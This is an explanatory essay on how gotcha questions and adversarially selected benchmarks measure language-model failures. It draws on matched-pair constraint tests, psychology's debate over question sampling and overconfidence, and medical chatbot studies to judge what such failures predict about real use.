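For the stricter test, the researchers built 100 new pairs, called CORE-100. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. In July 2026, ten models chose between two options seven times for each version. The first two columns of figures show how often they chose the action that respects the constraint.

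| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
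| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied the constraint when it was absent more often than they missed it when it was present, so scoring only the questions where it applies overstates their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly when the constraint applied but ranked fourth in balanced accuracy. Its accuracy dropped by 18 points when the constraint was absent, compared with the 28-point drop Li and colleagues found using looser pairs.

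The models also still failed on questions like the car wash one. On the 16 pairs about presence, they respected the constraint 73% of the time when it applied, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. When a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

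A further check suggests that prompt length does not explain these misses. The researchers added a clause stating the constraint to one copy of each prompt and an irrelevant clause of similar length to another. The irrelevant clause changed almost nothing. Stating the constraint raised accuracy above that baseline by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B. It helped the strongest models little because they seldom missed the constraint anyway.

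Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the comparison favors the raters because their own ratings decided which pairs to keep. At least four of the five had to agree on each version, which guarantees them a selectivity of at least 0.6. People who took no part in the selection would probably score below the raters' 0.867. Even 0.867 lies within the 95% confidence intervals of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the evidence that these three are less selective than people is weak.

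Balanced accuracy also counts both errors equally, which makes sense when testing whether a model's answer depends on the constraint. But the practical consequences can be very different. Someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets the card, but walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed.

### Prompts and graders

A prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything will look like a fix on any test where caution is always right. The car wash prompt studies have this weakness, because Jo never tried the job-interview template on a version where walking is the right answer.

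*The Model Says Walk* reports a test of three prompts on four models, using the matched pairs. The prompts told the model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Six of the 12 combinations lowered selectivity slightly. The only improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons was just 0.04, when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps.

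Listing the conditions had seemed to work on the 500 prompts, where the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on the matched pairs, its selectivity fell by 0.04. Llama 4 Scout's share on the 500 prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it improved on the other prompts while falling from 66.9% to 57.0% on those where the constraint applied. The matched pairs also use a different format, so the pairing may not explain all of the disagreement between the two sets of results.

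A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that were absent 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions where the constraint did apply hardly changed, so a test with only those questions would not have shown the harm.

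Li and colleagues reported far worse effects for the same kinds of prompts, which widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by more than 40 percentage points on average. But a language model graded those answers, whereas a simple program read the choices in the matched pairs. In one experiment, a GPT-5.4 grader that was told which constraint the scenario was about marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where that constraint no longer applied. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it agreed with the program on all 480 responses. A bad grader can thus create the bias that a paired test is supposed to measure, so the large effects that Li and colleagues reported need to be tested again with a program reading the choices.

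### What behavior leaves open

Selectivity shows whether a model's choice changes with the constraint, but not how the model arrives at that choice. A model that answers "walk" may not have detected that the car must be there, or it may have detected this but given more weight to the short distance.

Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from an open model's internal activations whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that the models encode the constraint but don't use it.

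The probe alone doesn't establish this. Information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, and the two versions of these scenarios predate the matched pairs, so the probe may have picked up other differences in wording. The researchers therefore copied the activations from one layer at the end of a prompt that stated the constraint and inserted them while the model was processing the prompt that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600. It had little effect on prompts that had no such constraint, stated or unstated, so it didn't simply transfer the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, the intervention changed almost nothing.

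Both models recommend walking to the car wash, yet they responded to the same intervention in opposite ways. The cause of the failure may therefore differ between models. The researchers changed only one layer, so GPT-OSS-20B could also be handling the constraint in a different layer or in several. Repeating the experiment on the matched pairs, with changes to more layers, would help decide between these explanations.

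## How the questions were chosen, and what the choice does to the score

Even a well-made pair of questions covers only a situation its author thought of. Estimating how often a model fails in general also requires knowing how the questions were chosen. Psychologists argued about this in the 1990s while debating whether people really overestimate how much they know.

### Brunswik's double standard

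In 1944 Egon Brunswik accused his fellow psychologists of a double standard. They carefully chose which people to test so that their results would hold for people in general, but they generalized from a few laboratory tasks to tasks elsewhere without asking how they had chosen those tasks. Hertwig and Ortmann explain in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy* that Brunswik wanted experimenters to choose tasks the way they choose people, by first defining the population of situations they want to draw conclusions about and then sampling from it, preferably at random.

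Hertwig and Ortmann illustrate the danger with Australian cities. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows only that Canberra is the capital. The 20 largest cities form 190 pairs. Canberra is in 19 of them and is the larger city in 14 of those, so the rule "the capital is larger" is right 74% of the time. This percentage is the rule's ecological validity in Brunswik's sense. A person who follows the rule and feels about 74% sure each time has judged their own knowledge correctly.

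The rule fails for Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide. If an experimenter asks only about Canberra paired with each of those five cities, the person will be wrong every time while feeling about 74% sure. If the experimenter asks about all 190 pairs, the same person's average confidence matches their accuracy, at 52%. They guess on the 171 pairs without Canberra, get about half of them right and report 50% confidence.

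### Overconfidence and trick questions

Studies of overconfidence typically asked people to choose between two answers and say how sure they were, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Gigerenzer reports that people who said they were 100% sure were usually right about 80% of the time. Warning them about overconfidence or offering them money for doing well hardly helped.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the problem lay in the questions. People who write general-knowledge tests like questions on which the usual clues mislead. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, for example, almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Test writers would be unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, because the usual clues lead to the right answer.

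To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students got 71.7% right, and their average confidence was 70.8%. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. They got 52.9% of those right, with an average confidence of 66.7%. A second experiment with a new random sample of cities gave similar results.

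The overconfidence came back when Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 of the city pairs that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions, so it had not disappeared simply because people know their limits better when the subject is cities. But these pairs were both selected and harder than average, so the check could not show whether the selection or the difficulty mattered.

The students also estimated how many answers they had got right in each set of 50. They were off by about one on the general-knowledge questions, but their estimates were about nine too low on the random city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare them to a wine taster who may be fairly sure about each wine but expects to miss more than that confidence implies, because a friend sometimes serves an untypical bottle. The students apparently expected a test to contain trick questions and lowered their estimates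 even when there were none. Someone who reads a collection of chatbot failures should make a similar correction.

### The reply about harder questions

In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied that the random questions had been easier. Overconfidence usually grows with difficulty (the hard-easy effect), so the gap between 72% and 53% correct could explain the whole result. They also found overconfidence on questions about U.S. states. People got 68% of the questions about population right, 51% of those about voting rates and 49% of those about education, and their average confidence was higher than their average accuracy. By 1997 the psychologist Gideon Keren considered it settled that overconfidence also occurs with carefully randomized questions.

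Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of data to settle the matter.

| | Selected questions (95 data sets) | Random questions (35 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on the selected and random questions, but they got more of the selected ones wrong. To separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of each kind with the same share of correct answers, 65% on average. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore affected overconfidence independently of difficulty, but random sampling removed only about half of the overconfidence on hard questions.

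Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the way such studies measure confidence. The scale starts at 50%, so a person who is guessing can report too much confidence but never too little. They calculated that random slips in using it would make perfectly calibrated people look 6 points overconfident on questions they get right half the time. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) showed mathematically that judges of all types will almost always appear more overconfident on harder sets of questions. The hard-easy effect is therefore poor evidence of a flaw in how people think. It can still be a practical problem for someone who mostly faces hard questions, such as an investor picking stocks, because good calibration on average questions won't prevent losses on hard ones.

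Like overconfidence, hindsight bias depends on how the questions are sampled. People show this bias when they learn an answer and then believe they would have known it anyway. Hertwig and Ortmann cite a 1997 study in which the bias appeared on 42% of selected questions and 29% of random ones.

### Random questions from which population?

Brunswik's remedy requires a population to sample from, and there is often no obvious one. In the Canberra example, the choice of population determines whether the capital rule beats a coin flip. The rule is right in 14 of 19 pairs among the 20 largest Australian cities, but in only 4 of 9 among the ten largest. Neither list is the correct one. A random draw from all 190 pairs of the 20 cities also assumes that people come across every pair equally often in daily life, which they don't.

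For AI models, a natural choice of questions would be the requests people send. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that what people ask a product depends on what they think it can do. If users believe a chatbot is bad at planning, they will seldom ask it to plan anything, and a sample of their requests will contain few planning mistakes. As the chatbot improves, users will trust it with harder work, and the old sample will no longer represent what they ask. A random sample of last month's requests is still the best available evidence about next month's, provided the users and their habits don't change much.

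### Humanity's Last Exam

Many AI benchmark makers keep only questions that models get wrong, rather than sampling at random. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes how its questions were chosen. Experts submitted questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes, and a program first gave each question to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass with one model getting it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Expert reviewers then narrowed these to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

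In about four attempts out of five, the models did too well for the question to go forward. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% therefore measures its performance on the questions that survived this filter, not on expert questions in general. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

The questions were nevertheless hard for models of that generation. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the check, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8% on the whole exam. If the filter had just collected chance mistakes by a few models, a model of similar strength from outside the check should have scored much higher. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the article, got 25.3%, though it is now well behind the leading models.

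Selection also makes the exam's confidence results harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues recorded each model's stated confidence and found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. They conclude that models fail to recognize when a question is beyond them. But question selection could also produce this pattern, as the overconfidence dispute suggests. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If someone keeps only the 200 questions it missed, and it gives the same answers with the same confidence, it will appear badly overconfident because all 200 answers are wrong.

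This can't be the whole explanation, because models that weren't used in the check were also badly calibrated, though they may make many of the same mistakes. Measuring confidence on all the submitted questions, including those the models answered correctly, would show how much overconfidence remains without selection.

A filter like this also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 submitted questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that models solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps 194 of the 970 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. Faulty questions now make up about 13% of the set. Reviewers can remove some of them, but after two rounds of checks, Phan and colleagues still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, which they describe as similar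 to other well-known benchmarks. The experts may be mistaken in some of those cases, but a model's failure on a disputed question is weak evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

### The dispute over selecting by failure

Researchers selected questions that models got wrong because, by the late 2010s, models were reaching top scores on new benchmarks so quickly that the benchmarks could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) proposed a "moving target", in which people write examples that the best current model gets wrong, researchers train a stronger model on them, and people then try to fool that one. The models had to judge whether one statement follows from another.

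*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website for collecting examples that fool a model but not another person. The second condition should exclude many unclear questions. Kiela and colleagues argued that models did very well on standard benchmarks but still failed simple examples and faltered in real use, weaknesses that a test can't reveal once models have mastered it.

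Bowman and Dahl agreed that the standard benchmarks were broken but thought this remedy made things worse. In their view, collecting examples that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It removes questions that test skills the filtering model has already mastered, so a new model could lack those skills without losing points. It also favors models that differ from the filtering model, whether or not they are better.

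Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of all questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a benchmark contains only the questions that A failed, A will score 0% and B will score 90%, although they are equally good. Even a worse model that fails 20% of all questions would score 80% if its mistakes were also unrelated to A's. If B instead shares half of A's mistakes, it will score 50%. Among equally good models, those that share more of A's mistakes will score lower.

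Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models in turn to filter four existing data sets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest. They then tested all 18 models on what remained.

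Stronger filters produced harder tests. On one data set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after the strongest filter none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. A model that shared its base model with the filter usually fell several places and never rose. The stronger filters also kept more examples on which the human labelers had disagreed, so the ranking came to depend on the most doubtful answers.

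Some of the instability was probably due to chance. When 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places in the ranking. Phang and colleagues also found less distortion in two data sets that people had written to fool particular models. The targeted model did worst, scoring below chance in two rounds of Nie and colleagues' data, but stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones. There were too few such data sets for a firm conclusion, and the models are tiny by today's standards. But the arithmetic of models A and B applies to models of any size. Humanity's Last Exam, which used five models to filter its questions, may have a milder form of the same problem.

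Measuring a good model's improvement on a random sample of easy questions takes many questions, because the model gets nearly all of them right and each answer provides little information. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many. Selecting hard questions avoids most of that extra testing.

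Bowman and Dahl suggest combining regular tests on unselected questions with occasional contests in which people try to fool each of several systems and compare how hard it is. This seems a good compromise because people look for each system's own weaknesses, so the contest doesn't penalize one system for having been used to filter the questions. The regular tests would still show whether a new model had lost an old skill.

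### From a test score to a failure rate

The same reasoning applies to gotcha questions. Let q be the share of requests that contain a misleading cue, such as the short distance to the car wash. Let f_m be the model's failure rate on those requests and f_r its failure rate on the rest. In use, the model fails at a rate of

q × f_m + (1 − q) × f_r.

Suppose that 0.5% of requests contain a misleading cue, and that the model fails 40% of those and 1% of the rest. A test made only of such requests will show a failure rate of 40%. In use, the rate is

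0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.2%.

Out of 100,000 requests, 500 contain a misleading cue and cause 200 failures. The other 99,500 cause 995 failures. A company that eliminated every failure caused by misleading cues would therefore reduce its total failures by only about a sixth.

The test can also rank the worse model higher. Suppose a second model fails 20% of the misleading requests but 1.5% of the rest. It fails half as often as the first model on the test, but about 1,590 times in 100,000 requests overall, compared with 1,195 for the first model.

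These figures depend on who sends the requests. A car wash chain's booking assistant might get misleading cues in 20% of its requests, and the first model would then fail 8.8% of the time. Someone who wants the model to fail can put a misleading cue in every request, and it would then fail 40% of the time.

A company can estimate q from a random sample of its own requests, but that sample will be too small to measure f_m, because only about ten in 2,000 requests would contain a misleading cue. It makes more sense to estimate f_m separately, with a few hundred questions written for the purpose. Survey researchers do something similar when they interview extra members of a small group and then weight each group by its share of the population.

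This works only if the written questions resemble the misleading requests users really send, and if the author keeps the questions the model answers correctly. If an author writes 500 questions and the model fails 200, the failure rate is 40%, but publishing only the failures would make it look like 100%. The SaliTrap benchmark therefore can't supply f_m, because its makers had a model rewrite requests that a strong model had handled correctly. The 100 matched pairs about hidden constraints are more suitable because the researchers chose them for agreement among people, not for failure by models, but they would also need checking against real requests.

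### What selection leaves intact

A real failure proves that the model can fail in that way, no matter how long someone searched for it. If a company promises that its assistant will never delete files without asking, one deletion in ten thousand tries refutes the promise. Selecting questions because they produce failures only prevents us from concluding how often those failures happen.

Selected failures can also suggest why a model or a person goes wrong. Someone who picks Canberra over Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide may well be using the capital rule. Nie and colleagues sorted the examples they collected by the kind of inference required, to find the models' weak points.

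The person might instead be picking the less famous city each time, which would produce the same five mistakes. To test this, one could pair Canberra with each of the 14 smaller cities on the list. A person who uses the capital rule will choose Canberra every time, while a person who prefers obscure cities will often choose the other one. But the capital rule gives the right answer to all 14 questions, so a benchmark that kept only the questions that person got wrong would have left them out.

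## Do failures on constructed questions predict failures in real use?

Someone who assumes that the capital is always the larger city will fail a quiz about Canberra and Australia's five biggest cities, but the assumption may never cause them problems elsewhere. Testing whether such failures matter requires comparing them with outcomes outside the quiz. Psychologists have done this for the classic bias problems and found mostly weak links between people's performance and their life outcomes. Researchers have barely begun to make this comparison for language models.

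### Errors and mistakes

Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, distinguished between the two terms in the title. An error is a judgment about a laboratory stimulus that departs from a model of how people should judge it. A mistake is a wrong judgment about something in the real world, such as a person one has met. Errors do no harm in themselves, and experimenters can detect them easily because they know exactly what the stimulus is. Mistakes can be dangerous, but detecting them requires a standard from outside the laboratory. Funder argued that an error implies a mistake only if the process behind it also produces wrong judgments in ordinary life, and that demonstrating the error can't establish this.

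He took vision research as his model. In the Ponzo illusion, two lines of equal length lie across a drawing of railroad tracks that converge toward the horizon, and the upper line looks longer. In a real landscape it would be longer, since a more distant object has to be larger to take up as much of the visual field. Vision researchers therefore treat the illusion as a clue to how people judge size, not as evidence that people see badly.

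Funder thought social psychologists had been less careful. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues randomly assigned one person in each pair to write quiz questions and the other to answer them. The contestants then rated themselves as less knowledgeable than the questioners, although anyone looks knowledgeable when they choose the questions. Ross and colleagues described this as a failure to allow for the roles. Funder replied that people must first learn that better performance usually indicates greater ability, and that the contestants had applied this sound rule to a case rigged to be an exception. The advice to walk 50 meters to a car wash likewise applies a sound rule, that short distances are better walked, to a rigged exception.

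This defense depends on rigged exceptions being rare in ordinary life, which is not always true. An employer who interviews job applicants also chooses the questions, and may overestimate their own knowledge as a result. Funder called research on errors almost completely irrelevant to the accuracy of social judgment. In later studies of other kinds of judgment, people who made more errors on tests reported somewhat worse outcomes in life, which suggests a less extreme conclusion.

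### Bias tests and people's lives

In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a test of decision-making competence built from standard laboratory tasks. *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, an entry in the UBC Sauder business school's catalog of such tests, gives sample items. In one, test takers imagine that they have ordered a big dessert and feel full after a few bites, then say whether they would be more likely to eat more or to stop. Stopping is the better answer because the money is gone either way. In another, they estimate the chance that they will have a car accident in the next year and, separately, the chance that their driving will be accident-free. The two answers should add up to 100%.

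The researchers compared people's test scores with a checklist of 41 bad outcomes over the previous ten years, ranging from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. For most outcomes, they first asked whether the person could have experienced them, so that people who had never flown didn't get credit for never missing a flight. The correlation between test scores and good outcomes was .29, which means that test scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (.29 squared). If both measures follow a normal distribution, the person with the higher test score in a randomly chosen pair will have the better record about 59% of the time.

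The same team later looked at each outcome separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). The 360 participants came from the Pittsburgh area and were 18 to 88 years old. Those who scored in the upper half on the test reported 33 of the 41 outcomes less often than those in the lower half. They were significantly more likely to report two others, getting lost while driving and owing more than $5,000 on a credit card. The debt result may be because banks are willing to lend more to people with good prospects.

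Poverty complicates the comparison because it can cause an eviction even when someone makes good decisions, and people of low social status also tended to score lower on the test (r = −.52). Controlling for age and social status weakened most of the links between test scores and outcomes, but about three quarters were still in the expected direction. All the outcomes were self-reported, so some participants may have forgotten or concealed their worst decisions.

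The competence test is also much broader than a set of trick questions. In one part, people choose a DVD player that meets a stated requirement, and in another, they guess how many of their peers think stealing is sometimes acceptable. The three-item Cognitive Reflection Test is closer to a set of gotcha questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

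Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, gave this test and a British version of the outcome checklist to 384 adults. The correlation was .14, which amounts to 2% of the variation, and it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for personality and decision-making style. A three-item test is a rough instrument, but that explains little of the weakness. Correcting for the reliability of the two measures (.71 and .88) would raise the correlation only to

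.14 / √(.71 × .88) ≈ .18.

The test is much better at predicting performance on other laboratory problems. Juanchich and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which it explained 11% of the variation in a score based on 15 classic reasoning tasks, beyond what measures of intelligence and thinking style explained. So trick questions can predict how someone will do on other trick questions without predicting much else.

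Toplak, West and Stanovich (2016), in *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks*, compared adults' scores on five bias tasks and three thinking dispositions with their reports of their own behavior in areas such as driving, gambling and money. They describe the associations as modest. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer problems with computer security and personal finance, and the associations were generally stronger in men. The tasks and dispositions still predicted outcomes after the researchers controlled for education and sex. But education is only a rough substitute for cognitive ability, so this does not establish that bias tasks measure anything an intelligence test does not.

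### How much cognitive ability explains

The link between bias tasks and intelligence depends on the format of the tasks and on who takes them. Scores on the full competence test had a correlation of .61 with Raven's matrices, an intelligence test based on visual patterns, meaning they shared about 37% of their variation. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives correlations of roughly .20 to .35 for many individual reasoning tasks, or 4% to 12% shared variation. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases, including the conjunction effect and framing effects, had no correlation with cognitive ability.

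Part of the disagreement is probably technical. A total over dozens of items is more reliable than a score on one task, and university students, who made up many of the samples, differ less in ability than the general public. The format of the test also matters. Stanovich and West report that framing, anchoring and several other biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. People who see both versions can notice that they are equivalent, and more intelligent people may be better at this. Everyday choices seldom come with a second version for comparison, so intelligence may protect people least from these biases on the tests that most resemble ordinary decisions.

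If a bias test predicts outcomes only because intelligent people score higher on it and have better outcomes, an intelligence test would be enough. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that their competence score still predicted outcomes after they controlled for cognitive ability. The evidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test is less favorable.

Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated two skills in the Cognitive Reflection Test, avoiding the obvious wrong answer and calculating the right one. On the bat-and-ball question, someone who says the ball costs 10 cents has fallen for the obvious answer, someone who says 20 cents has avoided it but miscalculated, and someone who says 5 cents has done both steps correctly. The researchers measured how often each person avoided the obvious answer and how often they were right after avoiding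 it. In a survey of 1,413 people, they used both measures to predict whether people's estimates of risk were consistent. A second study added choices about money and self-reported financial outcomes.

Numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict all of these. The tendency to avoid the obvious answer did not improve the predictions, although the need to avoid that answer is what makes the problem a trick question. The first study's measure of this tendency was rather unreliable, which would make any real effect harder to find, but a statistical model that allowed for measurement error gave similar results. An earlier experiment also suggests that arithmetic is a large part of the difficulty. Participants were told that a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and that the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No wrong answer comes readily to mind, yet 58% of people failed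 to work out that the bagel costs 12 cents.

There may be no single weakness for trick questions to measure. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found in two studies that performance on prominent bias tasks had very little in common. Most of what the tasks shared reflected numerical skill and a willingness to consider opposing views. We can therefore infer little from a person's failure on the Linda problem about whether they will commit the sunk cost fallacy.

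### A training effect that carried over

Correlations can't establish that the faulty reasoning on a test also causes bad decisions elsewhere. An experiment that improves the reasoning and then observes a later decision gives stronger evidence. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) studied 290 graduate business students in Paris who had signed up to play a detective video game. The game takes about 90 minutes and trains players to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Some of its exercises are classic laboratory puzzles. In one, players test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over, and learn to look for a card that could disprove it.

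The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular classes, and nobody linked the case to the game. Each student played the head of a racing team who had to decide whether to race on a cold day, with prize money making it tempting. The case resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern. Only a student who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

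Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. That is a 19% reduction, as given in the abstract on the journal's website, though the article's text has 29%. Students who had played also wrote down fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07.

Students chose their own sessions rather than being assigned at random, so those who played early may already have been better decision makers. To check, the researchers looked only at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. Among these, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained students. Because the two groups signed up for similar dates, differences in keenness are less likely to explain the result. The benefit also seemed to last. Of the students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose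 to race, which was not significantly different from the 56.8% of those who had trained more recently.

This experiment is the best evidence that reasoning on constructed problems affects a later decision in a different setting. The racing case is closer to a real decision than a card puzzle is, but it is also a constructed problem, with the decisive facts split between two graphs and no real engine at risk. The experiment therefore trained people on one set of constructed problems and tested them on another.

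The students' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict who would race, and neither did their grades or business school entrance exam scores. Both groups averaged more than two right answers out of three on the reflection test, which left little room to distinguish between them. A gotcha question that nearly every new model answers correctly would also predict little, even if the skill it measures is important.

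### Medical questions without the familiar answer

For language models, the closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have both altered exam questions and watched people use chatbots. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of the questions. A model that reasons about the patient should reject the remaining options, but one that looks for a familiar match may choose one of them.

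All six models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini, 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 34 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37 for GPT-4o and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which fits the results on altered puzzles.

The alteration also changes the task. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a test-taker only has to find the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" they have to decide that all the others are wrong. This would probably make the questions harder for medical students too, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had been relying on memory. But a doctor's first list of possible diagnoses may also lack the right one, so being able to reject every option is somewhat useful in practice.

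*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim et al., 2025) tested models on clinical questions written to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing that a problem needs a different one. Models including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini did worse than physicians and were overconfident in their answers. Scores on questions like these, which target a suspected weakness, don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

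In Funder's terms, both studies found errors. Neither checked whether the models with the largest drops also gave the worst advice in real use.

### From the exam to the conversation

Bean and colleagues (2026) observed people using chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source the participant would normally use.

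When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the group without a chatbot.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation, where some users left out symptoms and some did not act on a correct suggestion. Small differences in what users wrote could also greatly change the advice they got. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

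Neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients played by another language model predicted how badly people would do. The models did well on the tests and poorly in use, which is the kind of predictive failure that people worry about less. A developer who had removed every failure on trick questions might have had the same poor result, because a model can't weigh a symptom that the user never mentions.

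The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. So the rates probably don't apply to chatbots in late 2026, but a high exam score still doesn't prove that these chatbots do better with real users.

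The study also included no trick questions, so we can't tell whether they would have predicted the failures any better than ordinary questions. GPT-4o is the only model that both Bean's and Bedi's groups tested, and one model is not enough to compare a drop on altered questions with results in use.

### What would count as evidence for models

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability its makers claim to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess their construct validity. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. They recommend that benchmark makers define the ability, keep unrelated demands out of the test, choose representative tasks and analyze the errors.

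It is often unclear which ability a gotcha question measures. "Common sense", for example, could mean noticing an unstated requirement, guessing what a speaker intends or knowing that a car has to be at the car wash. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the others, just as people do well on some bias tasks and badly on others. Matched pairs are clearer because they measure whether an answer changes when one specified fact changes. But even a valid measure of that ability may not predict how a model will perform in real use. Showing that it does requires separate evidence.

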